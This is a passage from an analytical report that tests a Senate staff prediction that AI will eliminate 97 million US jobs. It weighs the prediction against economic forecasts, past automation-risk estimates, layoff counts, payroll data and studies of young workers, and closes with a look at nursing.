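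The economists gave that scenario a probability of 14%. If it happened, they expected labor force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the decline, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Their 80% range for participation in 2050 was wide, from 45.5% to 61%.

Displaced workers who find another job or keep looking for one remain in the labor force. A drop in participation of ten million people by 2050 would therefore be compatible with the loss of 97 million jobs by 2035 if about nine in ten of the displaced workers did one or the other.

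The survey closed at the end of February 2026, before most of the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, so the same economists might now think rapid progress more likely. That alone would not settle the argument, because Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

In September 2026, Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for 2030, which they call modest, substantial and extreme. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when AI takes over "cognitive" work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The economists give no probabilities for the scenarios.

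Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* includes a modest scenario, in which AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point, and a substantial one, in which employment in cognitive occupations falls by 4%. In the substantial scenario, about 2.5% of all US workers are displaced from knowledge work by 2030, and most of them have found a different occupation by then.

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The Senate staff apparently converted tasks into lost jobs one for one, but the economists do not do so even in this scenario, because some people keep their jobs and others move to work that AI doesn't affect.

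Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, so their scenarios do not apply to the staff's predictions for kitchens and warehouses. The scenarios also leave out the fall in spending that mass layoffs could cause. Some economists who reviewed an early draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

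The table compares these forecasts and adds the best-known prediction that the Senate staff quote, made by Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Gross or net | Horizon | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff | October 2025 | Jobs replaced, from task ratings | Gross | 10 years | 97 million |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | August 2026 | All jobs | Net | 2025–2035 | +5.9 million |
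| Ramírez and colleagues | September 2026 | Labor demand lost to automation | Gross | About 2035 | 36 million jobs |
| Ramírez and colleagues | September 2026 | Workers who must change occupation | After growth within occupations | About 2035 | 11 million (6–16 million) |
| Karger and colleagues | March 2026 | Jobs lost to AI through lower participation, if progress is rapid | Net | 2050 | About 10 million |
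| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | September 2026 | Cognitive jobs | Net | 2030 | −4% |
| Dario Amodei | May 2025 | Entry-level office jobs | Gross | 1 to 5 years | Half |

### What became of the executives' predictions

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, just past the one-year mark, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The five-year mark is May 2030, and reaching even 10% by then would take roughly 10 million more unemployed people.

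Amodei's position has moved back and forth since then. In January 2026 he described AI as a general substitute for human labor that could leave a lasting underclass. In May he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he argued that significant and lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology, and called for government responses including wage insurance and a universal basic income.

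Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far. He also forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year. Lichtenberg concludes that McCrory's data undermine the size and timing of Amodei's original warning without disproving it. That seems right, since Amodei's warning was about the future, which McCrory's data don't cover.

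Puri's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) still reported the five-year warning in November 2026. If the five years restart each time someone repeats the warning, no data can contradict it. The prediction about entry-level jobs is hard to check even with a fixed deadline, because no official statistic counts those jobs.

Other statements are even harder to test. The Senate staff quote Elon Musk's prediction, made without a date, that "probably none of us will have a job". They also cite a World Economic Forum survey in which 40% of companies planned to reduce their workforce because of AI. The survey is evidence of what employers intend, but it counts a company planning to cut 1% of its staff the same as one planning to cut half. Karger and colleagues quote Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, as saying that AI "will eliminate jobs",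 which would be true even if it eliminated very few.

### The 47% estimate and the 9% reply

The closest precedent for the Senate staff's figure is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Like the Senate staff, they started with O\*NET's descriptions of occupations and used a computer model to extend a judgment about technology to the whole economy.

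The judgment came from people. Frey and Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. The two then trained a statistical program on those 70, using nine O\*NET measures of the abilities they thought machines would find hardest, and had it calculate a probability of automation for 702 occupations. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describe the three kinds of difficulty that Frey and Osborne had in mind:

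- perceiving and handling objects, especially irregular ones in cluttered places
- creative intelligence
- social intelligence, such as persuading and negotiating

Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high-risk if its probability of being automated was above 70%, and 47% of American workers were in such occupations. ITIF's criticism of the Senate report wrongly describes their work as a prediction that 47% of jobs would disappear.

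In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn responded with a much lower figure, 9%, in a paper for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They objected that people with the same job title do different things. One bookkeeper may enter invoices alone all day while another spends half the week with clients. Arntz and her colleagues used a survey in which workers described their tasks, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's scores, and gave each worker a separate score.

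An invented occupation with 100 workers shows why this matters. Thirty of them do routine work and have a 90% risk, and the other 70 do more varied work and have a 65% risk. The average is 72.5%, so a method that scores whole occupations puts all 100 workers at high risk. A method that scores individuals puts only 30 there, even though the work and the assumptions about the technology are the same.

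Rinehart cites the difference between the 47% and 9% estimates as a warning about the Senate staff's model, though he attributes the lower figure to the accounting firm PwC. The warning is fair because the staff, too, gave everyone in an occupation the same score. They did not use a cutoff, however, so the problem with cutoffs doesn't affect their total.

### How the occupations at risk have fared

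Michael Handel checked such predictions against employment data in a 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*. He examined 27 occupations that well-known writings on robots and AI had used as examples. Total employment in these occupations grew 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, from 31.2 million jobs to 33.5 million, while all US employment grew 6.6%.

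Eight of Handel's 27 occupations are also among the 20 listed in the Senate staff report. All eight grew between 2008 and 2018, and their combined employment rose by about 13%. The table shows four of them and two other occupations that shrank.

| Occupation | BLS projection, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 | Senate staff's loss over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | +13.7% | +29.7% | 89% |
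| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% | 83% |
| Laborers and material movers | −0.8% | +27.5% | 81% |
| Stockers and order fillers | +7.2% | +10.6% | 76% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% | Not listed |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% | Not listed |

The three occupations with the largest losses in the Senate report were thus already standard examples of jobs at risk, and each then grew by more than a quarter. But BLS also did poorly on programmers and telemarketers. It expected small declines, and roughly half of those jobs disappeared. These two cases fit Frey and Osborne's earlier complaint that BLS projections lag behind technology, but they don't prove it. Handel notes that older computing, including software that let companies move work abroad, also affected many of these occupations. Telemarketing had already lost 37% of its jobs between 1999 and 2009.

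Handel also found that occupations that shrank by at least half per decade from 1999 to 2018 had held 1% of all jobs in 1999. Among occupations with more than 250,000 workers, the share was 0.3%. The Senate staff predict losses above 50% for 15 of their 20 occupations, all with more than 250,000 workers. Handel's figures are for net changes in employment, whereas new hiring could offset some of the losses the staff predict. If little hiring followed, most of the 20 occupations would shrink at a rate that has been very rare among large occupations.

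Broady and colleagues tested Frey and Osborne's scores on data from 2019 to 2024. They used 70 occupations, chosen from those where Microsoft's Copilot assistant was most and least applicable.

| Frey and Osborne's risk | Occupations | Number that shrank | Average change in employment | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | 21 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (30 to 70%) | 18 | 11 | −6% | +21% |
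| Low (under 30%) | 16 | 8 | +8% | +22% |

Low-risk occupations did better on average, which partly supports the old scores. But half of them shrank, and the moderate group did worse than the high-risk one. Small occupations can also distort the averages, because each occupation counts equally, however few people work in it. Fashion models had a 98% risk score, yet their employment rose by 131% and their pay by 124%. Without them, average employment in the high-risk group fell by about 6%, the same as in the moderate group, and average pay rose by 23%. Consumer prices rose by roughly 23% in those years, so pay in most groups did little more than keep up with inflation.

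The pandemic falls in the middle of this period, and Broady and colleagues do not claim that automation caused any of the changes. They also found that employment rose by about 4% in the occupations where Copilot was most applicable and fell by about 1% in those where it was least applicable.

ITIF dismisses the whole approach on the basis of one pair of occupations. Insurance underwriters, which it gives as Frey and Osborne's highest-risk occupation, grew by 16.4% from 2013 to the end of 2021, while recreational therapists, the lowest-risk one, declined by 8.9%. ITIF chose this pair to be striking, and someone who wanted to vindicate Frey and Osborne could just as easily choose telemarketers. Frey and Osborne gave them a 99% probability of automation, and in the Chicago data telemarketing lost 51% of its jobs in five years.

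### What an old failure can show about AI now

A forecast that automation will cut jobs can fail because the machines don't arrive, or because they arrive and employment holds up anyway. Most of the growth Handel found looks like the first kind of failure. Restaurants did not have robots that could run a kitchen in 2018, so the growth in fast food jobs is evidence that people overestimated the robots, but hardly evidence of what restaurants would do with robots that worked.

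The comparison with Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast is only limited evidence against the Senate report. AI in 2026 can do far more than the technology of 2013, so a new forecast could be right even if theirs was wrong. Their period of a decade or two also doesn't end until 2033.

"The Future of Employment" gave writers a 4% probability of automation and editors about 6%, because creative work seemed out of reach for computers. Both are now among the occupations where Copilot is most applicable. Informed people looking at O\*NET descriptions misjudged which abilities machines would acquire first, and GPT-4.1 could have made similar errors in its forecast for 2035. Such errors can make a total too low or too high.

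The record of earlier forecasts is stronger evidence against converting a risk score directly into a number of lost jobs. Neither Frey and Osborne's scores nor scores based on Copilot use predicted well which occupations would shrink. The Senate staff rely on this conversion and give no reason to think it works better now.

The history of earlier automation is also evidence against a sudden collapse in employment, though it is weaker evidence because AI can do a wider range of work than earlier machines. Handel recounts that computers and factory automation caused similar alarm in the 1950s and 1960s, with congressional hearings and a presidential commission. Then economic growth picked up, unemployment fell to 3.5%, and the issue faded.

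Stable employment figures in 2026 don't show which forecast is right either. Korinek and colleagues point out that AI's muted effects so far could mean either that its impact will stay small or that a much larger change has only begun. Their three scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so current data that fit the modest scenario fit the extreme one almost as well. Anthropic's economists think it could become clear in the next year or two which path the economy is on, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

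## What layoffs and employment data show so far

Besides using GPT-4.1's ratings, the Senate staff reviewed large employers' filings, investor calls and public statements for their report, and concluded that "some corporations are already beginning to replace workers." Because this claim is about the present, it can already be checked against layoff and employment figures.

### The companies in the report

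The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's main exhibit is a table that lists, for each of seven companies, a statement about AI or automation alongside recent job cuts, profits and executive pay. The version below leaves out profits and pay.

| Company | Statement about AI or automation | Job cuts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Expects AI to reduce its corporate workforce in the next few years | 27,000 since 2022 |
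| JPMorgan Chase | Expects operations staff, who use new AI tools, to shrink by about 10% over five years | 1,000 planned in February 2025 |
| Meta | Thinks AI that surpasses human intelligence is in sight | 21,000 since 2022, and 3,600 planned for 2025 |
| Microsoft | Is investing in AI across the company | 10,000 in 2023, and more than 15,000 in 2025 |
| United Parcel Service (UPS) | Delivered the same volume with three million fewer hours | 20,000 planned for 2025 |
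| UnitedHealth | Expects AI to direct over half of its calls "to the best resource" | Buyouts to cut at least 30,000 |
| Walmart | Has automated more than half of its fulfillment center volume | 70,000 in five years |

In these statements, none of the companies named AI as the cause of the listed cuts. Amazon and JPMorgan did link AI to smaller workforces, but only in the future. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made his statement in 2025, while the company's 27,000 cuts go back to 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. UPS tied its 20,000 planned cuts to delivering fewer packages for Amazon, its largest customer. Meta and Microsoft described their investments and didn't mention replacing their own employees.

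The UnitedHealth example is weaker than it looks in the staff's summary, which quotes the company as expecting that "AI will direct over half of our calls" but leaves out the words "to the best resource". Directing a call means choosing who or what should handle it, and that can still be a person.

The cuts in the table add up to about 198,000 jobs over roughly five years, some of them outside the United States. Even if AI had caused all of them, they would equal 0.2% of the 97 million. The company evidence shows that some large employers expect to need fewer people, but it can't show that AI was already replacing workers on any significant scale.

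Two of the seven have since made much larger cuts. Amazon announced plans to cut 14,000 corporate jobs three weeks after the report came out, and another 16,000 in January 2026. In the first announcement, it praised AI as a transformative technology and said it needed fewer layers of management. Two days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really about AI, at least not yet, but about the company's culture. UPS cut 48,000 jobs in 2025 and said in January 2026 that it would cut up to 30,000 more, again mostly because it was carrying less for Amazon.

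### Payrolls and announced layoffs

US employers are hiring very little, but unemployment is low. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 86,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Payrolls have grown by an average of 71,000 a month so far in 2026. Unemployment fell from 4.1% in October to 4% in November, partly because the labor force shrank by 178,000.

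Weak hiring has explanations other than AI. Economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, the average gain of 47,000 jobs over the last three months is by most estimates enough to keep unemployment from rising. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cites high interest rates and inflation.

Payroll figures are also too imprecise to reveal a small effect. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows that the latest revisions lowered September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000. If AI were eliminating 20,000 jobs a month, a revision of that size would hide the loss.

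The most widely quoted count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts US-based employers have announced and records the reasons they gave. The total for November was 75,321, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 20,992 of those cuts (28%) to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. The 2025 figures in the table below come from *Challenger Report* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2025), and the second row and the shares are calculated from the totals.

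| Announced cuts | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| All others | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% |

AI's share of job cuts quadrupled partly because other cuts fell by half. In 2025, the other cuts included 293,753 that employers attributed to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. Without those, AI's share would have been 6%. But the number of cuts attributed to AI also rose by 160%.

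The monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI varies widely. A later update to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2025) lists AI as the leading reason for job cuts in March 2026, with 15,341. The count fell to about 1,300 by October, then was 16 times higher in November. One company may account for much of that jump. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said in November that it would use automation to help cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. That month, announced cuts in Ohio rose to 15,790, from 1,380 a year earlier, and consumer products companies had their highest total since at least 2012. If Challenger counted the whole plan at once, the November figure includes job cuts that will be spread over several years.

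Most of the industries where the Senate staff expect the largest losses do not stand out in these figures. Retailers and warehousing companies each announced 77% fewer cuts than in the same months of 2025, although the staff expect large losses among retail salespersons, cashiers, stockers and hand movers. Technology companies announced the most cuts, with 178,450. But the range of employers who blame AI is widening. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer products makers and insurers now cite it too.

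### Why the count of AI layoffs could be wrong

A company that hired too many people or lost customers can blame AI and present its layoffs as modernization, a practice that critics call AI washing. In CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, the management scholar Peter Cappelli calls some of these announcements spin and says they are "the kind of thing investors want to hear". Zhao, another expert in the article, gives a less cynical explanation, which is that a company may cut staff in one product area to pay for AI in another. In that case, AI contributes to the layoffs without taking over the work of the people who lost their jobs.

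The count can also be too low. An employer who wants to avoid bad publicity can call cuts caused by AI a restructuring. JPMorgan warns in filings quoted by the Senate staff that displacement by AI could require the bank to "manage impacts on morale and retention", so companies have a reason to keep quiet. And a company that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce, even if AI now does their work.

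Challenger's list leaves out most job losses. It averaged 63,000 announced cuts a month in 2026, or about 3% of the nearly 2 million jobs that, by Pethokoukis's figure, the economy eliminates every month. If AI were also responsible for 21% of those losses, it would be eliminating about 400,000 jobs a month, half the pace the staff's prediction requires. AI's share is very unlikely to be that high, because large companies that announce layoffs publicly are probably also the ones most likely to use AI or talk about it. Still, AI could have eliminated more than the 142,393 jobs attributed to it on the list.

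### Young workers in exposed occupations

Employment records don't depend on employers' explanations for job cuts. The best-known study of these records uses payroll data through June 2026 from ADP, which processes pay for more than 25 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares occupations that are more and less exposed to AI within age groups. It finds no sign of widespread job displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in more exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

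The gap has grown with each version of the paper. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) put it at 13% in August 2025. It was 16% with data through September 2025, according to Silicon Canals, which says the main sample followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Both estimates adjust for shocks to whole firms, so a company cutting all its departments in a bad year doesn't count as an effect of AI. The 19% figure may not use exactly the same definition, but the researchers also say the gap has widened steadily.

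The 19% gap measures employment relative to less exposed peers, not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs. Suppose 100,000 young people worked in exposed occupations at the start, and employment among their less exposed peers then grew by 10%. Keeping pace would have meant 110,000 jobs, so a 19% gap leaves about 89,000, a fall of 11% from the start. Moves between the two groups also count twice. If 1,000 young people become electricians instead of programmers, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the comparison group, although nobody is out of work.

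The comparison can therefore show whether young people's jobs are shifting away from exposed occupations, but not how AI affects total employment, because anything that raises or lowers employment equally in both groups leaves the gap unchanged.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) disputes AI's role but acknowledges that the gap is robust in several ways. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms, and when they control for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates and how easily people can do the job from home. It shrinks when they control for education, which suggests that part of it may reflect a bad job market for all new graduates. The gap comes from fewer hires rather than more departures, so it would mostly not show up in counts of layoffs.

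Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, reach a similar but more tentative result in *Labor market impacts of AI*. Their measure, "observed exposure", combines what language models could do in an occupation with what people use Claude for at work, and gives more weight to uses that automate tasks than to uses that assist workers. They find no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. The rate at which young people started new jobs in exposed occupations fell by about 14% compared with 2022, but the drop was barely statistically significant. Their measure is closer to real use than a rating of what AI might do, though it reflects only one company's product.

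A third approach is to compare employers. Frank and colleagues describe a study of firms that advertised jobs dedicated to generative AI, which produces text or images. From 2023 on, junior employment at these firms fell relative to firms that had posted no such jobs. This is closer to a test of adoption because it compares firms in the same economy that used AI with firms that didn't, or at least not as openly. But firms choose whether to adopt AI. If the adopters were also the firms that had hired too many juniors during the pandemic, their junior employment might have fallen anyway.

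### Whether the trouble began before ChatGPT

In a paper first published in January 2026 and revised in October, Frank and colleagues argue that the job market in exposed occupations began to deteriorate months before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. If language models caused the deterioration, it should have started after they came into wide use.

The analysis used unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025, which list claimants' most recent occupation by state and month. Dividing the number of claimants from an occupation by the number of workers in it gives a rough probability that someone in that occupation is claiming benefits. The records cover 22 broad groups of occupations. In the 2023 exposure ratings, construction was the least exposed group and computer and mathematical work was the most exposed.

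People in occupations exposed to AI normally have a 20 to 80% lower risk of unemployment than other workers. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. But risk in the most exposed occupations leveled off after ChatGPT's release instead of rising faster. Several other measures of exposure gave similar results, including one based on how people use Claude.

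The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues tested whether this could explain the pattern by letting interest rates affect exposed occupations more than others in their model. AI exposure had a large and highly significant effect on unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release, but the effect was no longer significant once the model allowed for this difference. Adding the AI exposure effect to that model explained less than 0.1% more of the variation in unemployment risk.

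That is a serious problem for any study that treats November 2022 as a clean dividing line. It is weaker evidence that AI had no effect. High interest rates and language models arrived within months of each other, so a statistical model has little to separate them with, and it could credit interest rates with some of what AI did. Frank and colleagues name other possible causes too:

- technology companies reversing the hiring boom of the pandemic
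- a tax change in 2022 that made firms deduct software developers' salaries over five years instead of at once
- changes in remote work

They say that they can't decide among these.

Unemployment claims also miss the group that matters most here, since many new graduates have never had a job that entitles them to benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class they measured:

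*Job gap* = 100 × (*class's share of new exposed jobs* − *class's share of all new jobs*) ÷ *class's share of all new jobs*

If the class of 2022 took 10% of all new jobs in a month but only 8% of those most exposed to AI, its gap would be −20%. The classes of 2013 to 2020 all followed nearly the same path, taking more than their share of exposed jobs in the first four months after graduating. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were already doing worse than earlier classes before ChatGPT's release, and their gaps hardly changed when it came out. They also fell short in better-paid jobs generally, so the shortfall was not specific to work that AI can do.

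Some of their results fit an AI effect better. New graduates usually earn more in jobs more exposed to AI, but that advantage was about 70% smaller after ChatGPT's release. However, graduates whose courses covered more of the skills language models are good at found work faster after the release, which would be odd if those skills had lost their value. The effects are small, and students choose their own courses, so neither finding is strong evidence about AI's effect on jobs.

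Frank and colleagues think it unlikely that employers stopped hiring in 2022 because they anticipated AI, which is an obvious objection to the timing argument. They point to an experiment in which researchers showed employers evidence of what AI could do. The employers raised their estimates of how much office work AI could automate but did not change their hiring plans. Frank and colleagues also cite researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline before ChatGPT, and that junior and senior positions fell at similar rates.

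The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Something other than language models probably started the decline in 2022, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a gap that widened gradually, so their account doesn't depend on a sudden break when ChatGPT appeared. It is harder to explain why the gap was still growing in 2026. The end of a pandemic hiring boom seems a poor explanation so many years later, although interest rates remain high. The unemployment records end in October 2025, before the largest improvements in AI's ability to do office work, so researchers can't use them to rule out that AI has since become the main cause. To find out, they would need data linking individual workers to the AI their employers use.

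### Whole occupations and call centers

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. It measures the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore an earlier mix. If clerks fell from 10% of workers to 7% and nurses rose by the same amount, that share would be 3%. In October 2025 the lab found that the mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when the internet was new, and that some of the shift had begun in 2021. This method would detect a collapse in particular occupations, but it would miss cuts that hit all occupations equally or older workers replacing younger ones within an occupation.

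More recently the lab's research director, Ryan Nunn, told CFO Brew that hiring in finance and insurance had softened a little as those industries adopted AI. But hiring had softened in the rest of the economy too.

Direct counts show that employment in 18 AI-exposed occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. The difference is small, equal to about 1% of the jobs in those occupations. The data cover only one year, which ended before the staff wrote their report.

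Call centers are a better test of a single prediction because chatbots already answer routine questions. The staff expect the US to lose 83% of its customer service representatives in ten years. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

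That decline follows more than a decade of growth, but it is about 2% a year. An occupation would have to shrink by about 16% a year to lose 83% of its jobs in ten years. At 2% a year, it would lose about 18%. The comparison is loose, since Revelio's figure is global and many customer service representatives work outside call centers. The figure also doesn't measure what happens to the workers. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of those who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

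### How the pace compares with 97 million

A loss of 97 million jobs spread evenly over ten years would be about 808,000 a month. About 11 million jobs would be gone by early December 2026, 14 months after the report's publication.

| Measure | Jobs per month |
|---|---|
| Senate staff's prediction, spread evenly | −808,000 |
| All announced cuts, January–November 2026 | −63,000 |
| Announced cuts attributed to AI, January–November 2026 | −13,000 |
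| Net change in payrolls, 2026 average | +71,000 |

Announced job cuts attributed to AI are less than 2% of the 808,000 a month that the prediction requires. The payroll figure is a net change, so it can't by itself rule out displacement on that scale. But if each displaced worker took six months to find a new job, these losses would add nearly 5 million people to those unemployed through ordinary job losses. The November total was 6.9 million, and with an unemployment rate of 4%, it is unlikely to include that many extra people.

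The economy is almost certainly not losing jobs to AI at the average pace the prediction requires. But the staff never said the losses would be spread evenly over time, and there are good reasons to expect a slow start. Companies need time to reorganize, and Procter & Gamble's plan runs to 2030. AI's abilities are also growing much faster than its effects on employment. Frank and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task a leading model can complete half the time has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to 16 hours in a year. A tool can go from useless to good enough for a particular job quite suddenly, and employers may do little until it does.

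The next table shows three ways to reach 97 million in ten years.

| Yearly losses | First year | Fifth year | Tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | 9.7 million | 9.7 million | 9.7 million |
| Grow by 50% a year | 0.9 million | 4.3 million | 32.9 million |
| Double every year | 0.09 million | 1.5 million | 48.5 million |

The current figures are consistent with the last row but hard to reconcile with the first. Employers attributed more job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026 than the doubling path requires in its first year, and the count more than doubled from 2025. This does not support the prediction, because a small number can reach almost any total if it keeps doubling for long enough.

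A slow start also makes the loss of all 97 million jobs by 2035 much less believable, because every year of small losses leaves more jobs to eliminate in each remaining year. If losses doubled every year, half of them would come in the tenth year, when employers would have to eliminate more than a quarter of the jobs that existed in 2023. Even very capable AI would probably take more than a year to install, especially in kitchens and warehouses.

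Employment data may not give much warning, though. AI would eliminate about 1.5 million jobs in the fifth year of the doubling path, only about 6% of the jobs that the US economy eliminates in an ordinary year.

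## Registered nurses and truck drivers

Registered nurses and heavy truck drivers account for about 2.3 million of the 97 million jobs that Senate staff predicted AI could eliminate. The staff's percentages for the two occupations are similar, at 40% for nurses and 47% for drivers, but hospitals and trucking companies would face very different obstacles in cutting that many jobs.

The staff apparently gave partial credit for tasks that still need a person, so neither percentage necessarily means that GPT-4.1 predicted a machine would do any of the tasks alone.

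### Paperwork, alarms and bedside care

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered Nurses* lists ten typical duties, including recording symptoms, giving medicines and teaching families how to manage an illness. Software can help with most of them, though far more with some than others.

Documentation is the easiest part of a nurse's job to automate. Speech recognition and a language model can turn a bedside conversation into a draft note, or summarize a long chart before a shift change. The nurse still has to check the draft, because the next person to treat the patient will rely on it. If writing a note takes six minutes and checking a draft takes two, a nurse with 15 notes saves an hour, about 8% of a 12-hour shift.

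Monitoring is different because it can create work for nurses as well as save it. Suppose a hospital uses AI to warn of sudden deterioration, which happens to 10 of every 1,000 patients during a shift. The system catches nine of the ten but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the other 990. Nurses get about 58 alerts, roughly 49 of them false. At ten minutes each, the false alarms take more than eight hours of nursing time. The hospital may well want the system anyway, since it could save lives, but the hospital wouldn't need fewer nurses.

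Triage means deciding which patients need attention first. A chatbot can ask callers about their symptoms and rank the callers by urgency. But wrongly reassuring someone with chest pain does much more harm than sending a healthy person to a nurse, so a careful designer would make the chatbot refer doubtful cases to a nurse. The savings would therefore come mainly from simple calls.

In virtual nursing, a remote nurse uses video to handle tasks such as admission questions and discharge instructions for patients on several wards. This moves work from the bedside nurse to the remote nurse, so the hospital saves labor only if the remote nurse is faster or AI takes over part of the conversation.

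Bedside care is the hardest part of nursing to automate. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, nurses spend much of a shift on their feet, and they injure their backs because they often have to lift and move patients. A delivery robot can save a nurse a walk to the supply room, but turning a frail patient in bed without pulling out a tube is much harder than the tasks in the robot tests described earlier. A mistake could also injure someone.

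Some nurses are educators, consultants or administrators, and AI could probably do more of their work than of a bedside nurse's. But hospitals account for 59% of nursing jobs. If those jobs all remained, AI would have to eliminate almost every nursing job in clinics, nursing homes, schools, home care and other settings to reach the Senate report's figure of 1.31 million.

### From saved minutes to fewer nurses

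Saving some of each nurse's time doesn't automatically let a hospital employ fewer nurses. If AI saves each of the six nurses on a ward 10% of the shift, the ward gains the equivalent of 0.6 of a nurse, so the manager can't send one home without giving the others more work. The saving has to reach one sixth, or two hours of a 12-hour shift, before five nurses can do the work of six. A large hospital could combine small savings by moving nurses between wards, but only if they have the skills each ward needs.

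In some places the law would prevent the manager from cutting jobs even then. California has limited the number of patients per nurse since 2004. The limit is five on general medical and surgical wards and two in intensive care, so a 30-patient general ward needs six nurses however little paperwork they have. Most states set no such limits, so most hospitals could legally cut jobs when nurses' work takes less time. If more states passed ratio laws, the staff report's figure for nurses would be much less likely.

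Licensing is a weaker protection. A registered nurse must graduate from an approved program and pass an exam to get a state license, and software can't hold one. But licensing law mostly determines who may do the work and who is responsible for it, not how many people a hospital must employ.

Hospitals might also use AI to shift some of registered nurses' work to lower-paid staff. Licensed practical nurses, who have less training, earn a median of $64,400 a year, compared with $97,550 for registered nurses. If software helped practical nurses assess patients more reliably, hospitals would have a reason to ask states to let them do more. Registered nurses could then lose jobs even if AI took over none of their tasks completely. The official projections show no such shift. Over ten years, they have jobs for practical nurses growing by 3.0%, more slowly than jobs for registered nurses, and jobs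 for nurse practitioners, who have more training and can diagnose and treat patients, growing by 41.0%.

Unions are another obstacle. National Nurses United, the country's largest union of registered nurses, wants employers to prove that an AI tool is safe before they use it, and it opposes replacing hands-on care with remote monitoring. Its members have an interest in keeping nursing jobs, but they also see mistakes that a hospital's purchasing department might miss.

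### Nursing jobs in 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that registered nursing jobs will grow 5.6%, from 3,465,400 in 2025 to 3,660,100 in 2035, according to WageDex's *Registered Nurse Job Outlook* (2026), which republishes the government's figures. The average growth for all occupations is 3.5%. BLS expects older people and those with chronic illnesses such as heart disease and diabetes to need more care.

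Nursing employment has grown faster than expected so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3,300,100 nursing jobs in 2023 and projected 197,200 more by 2033. By 2025 there were 165,300 more than in 2023, or 84% of the projected ten-year increase. Some of that growth could be a correction of earlier estimates, but there is no sign of a decline.

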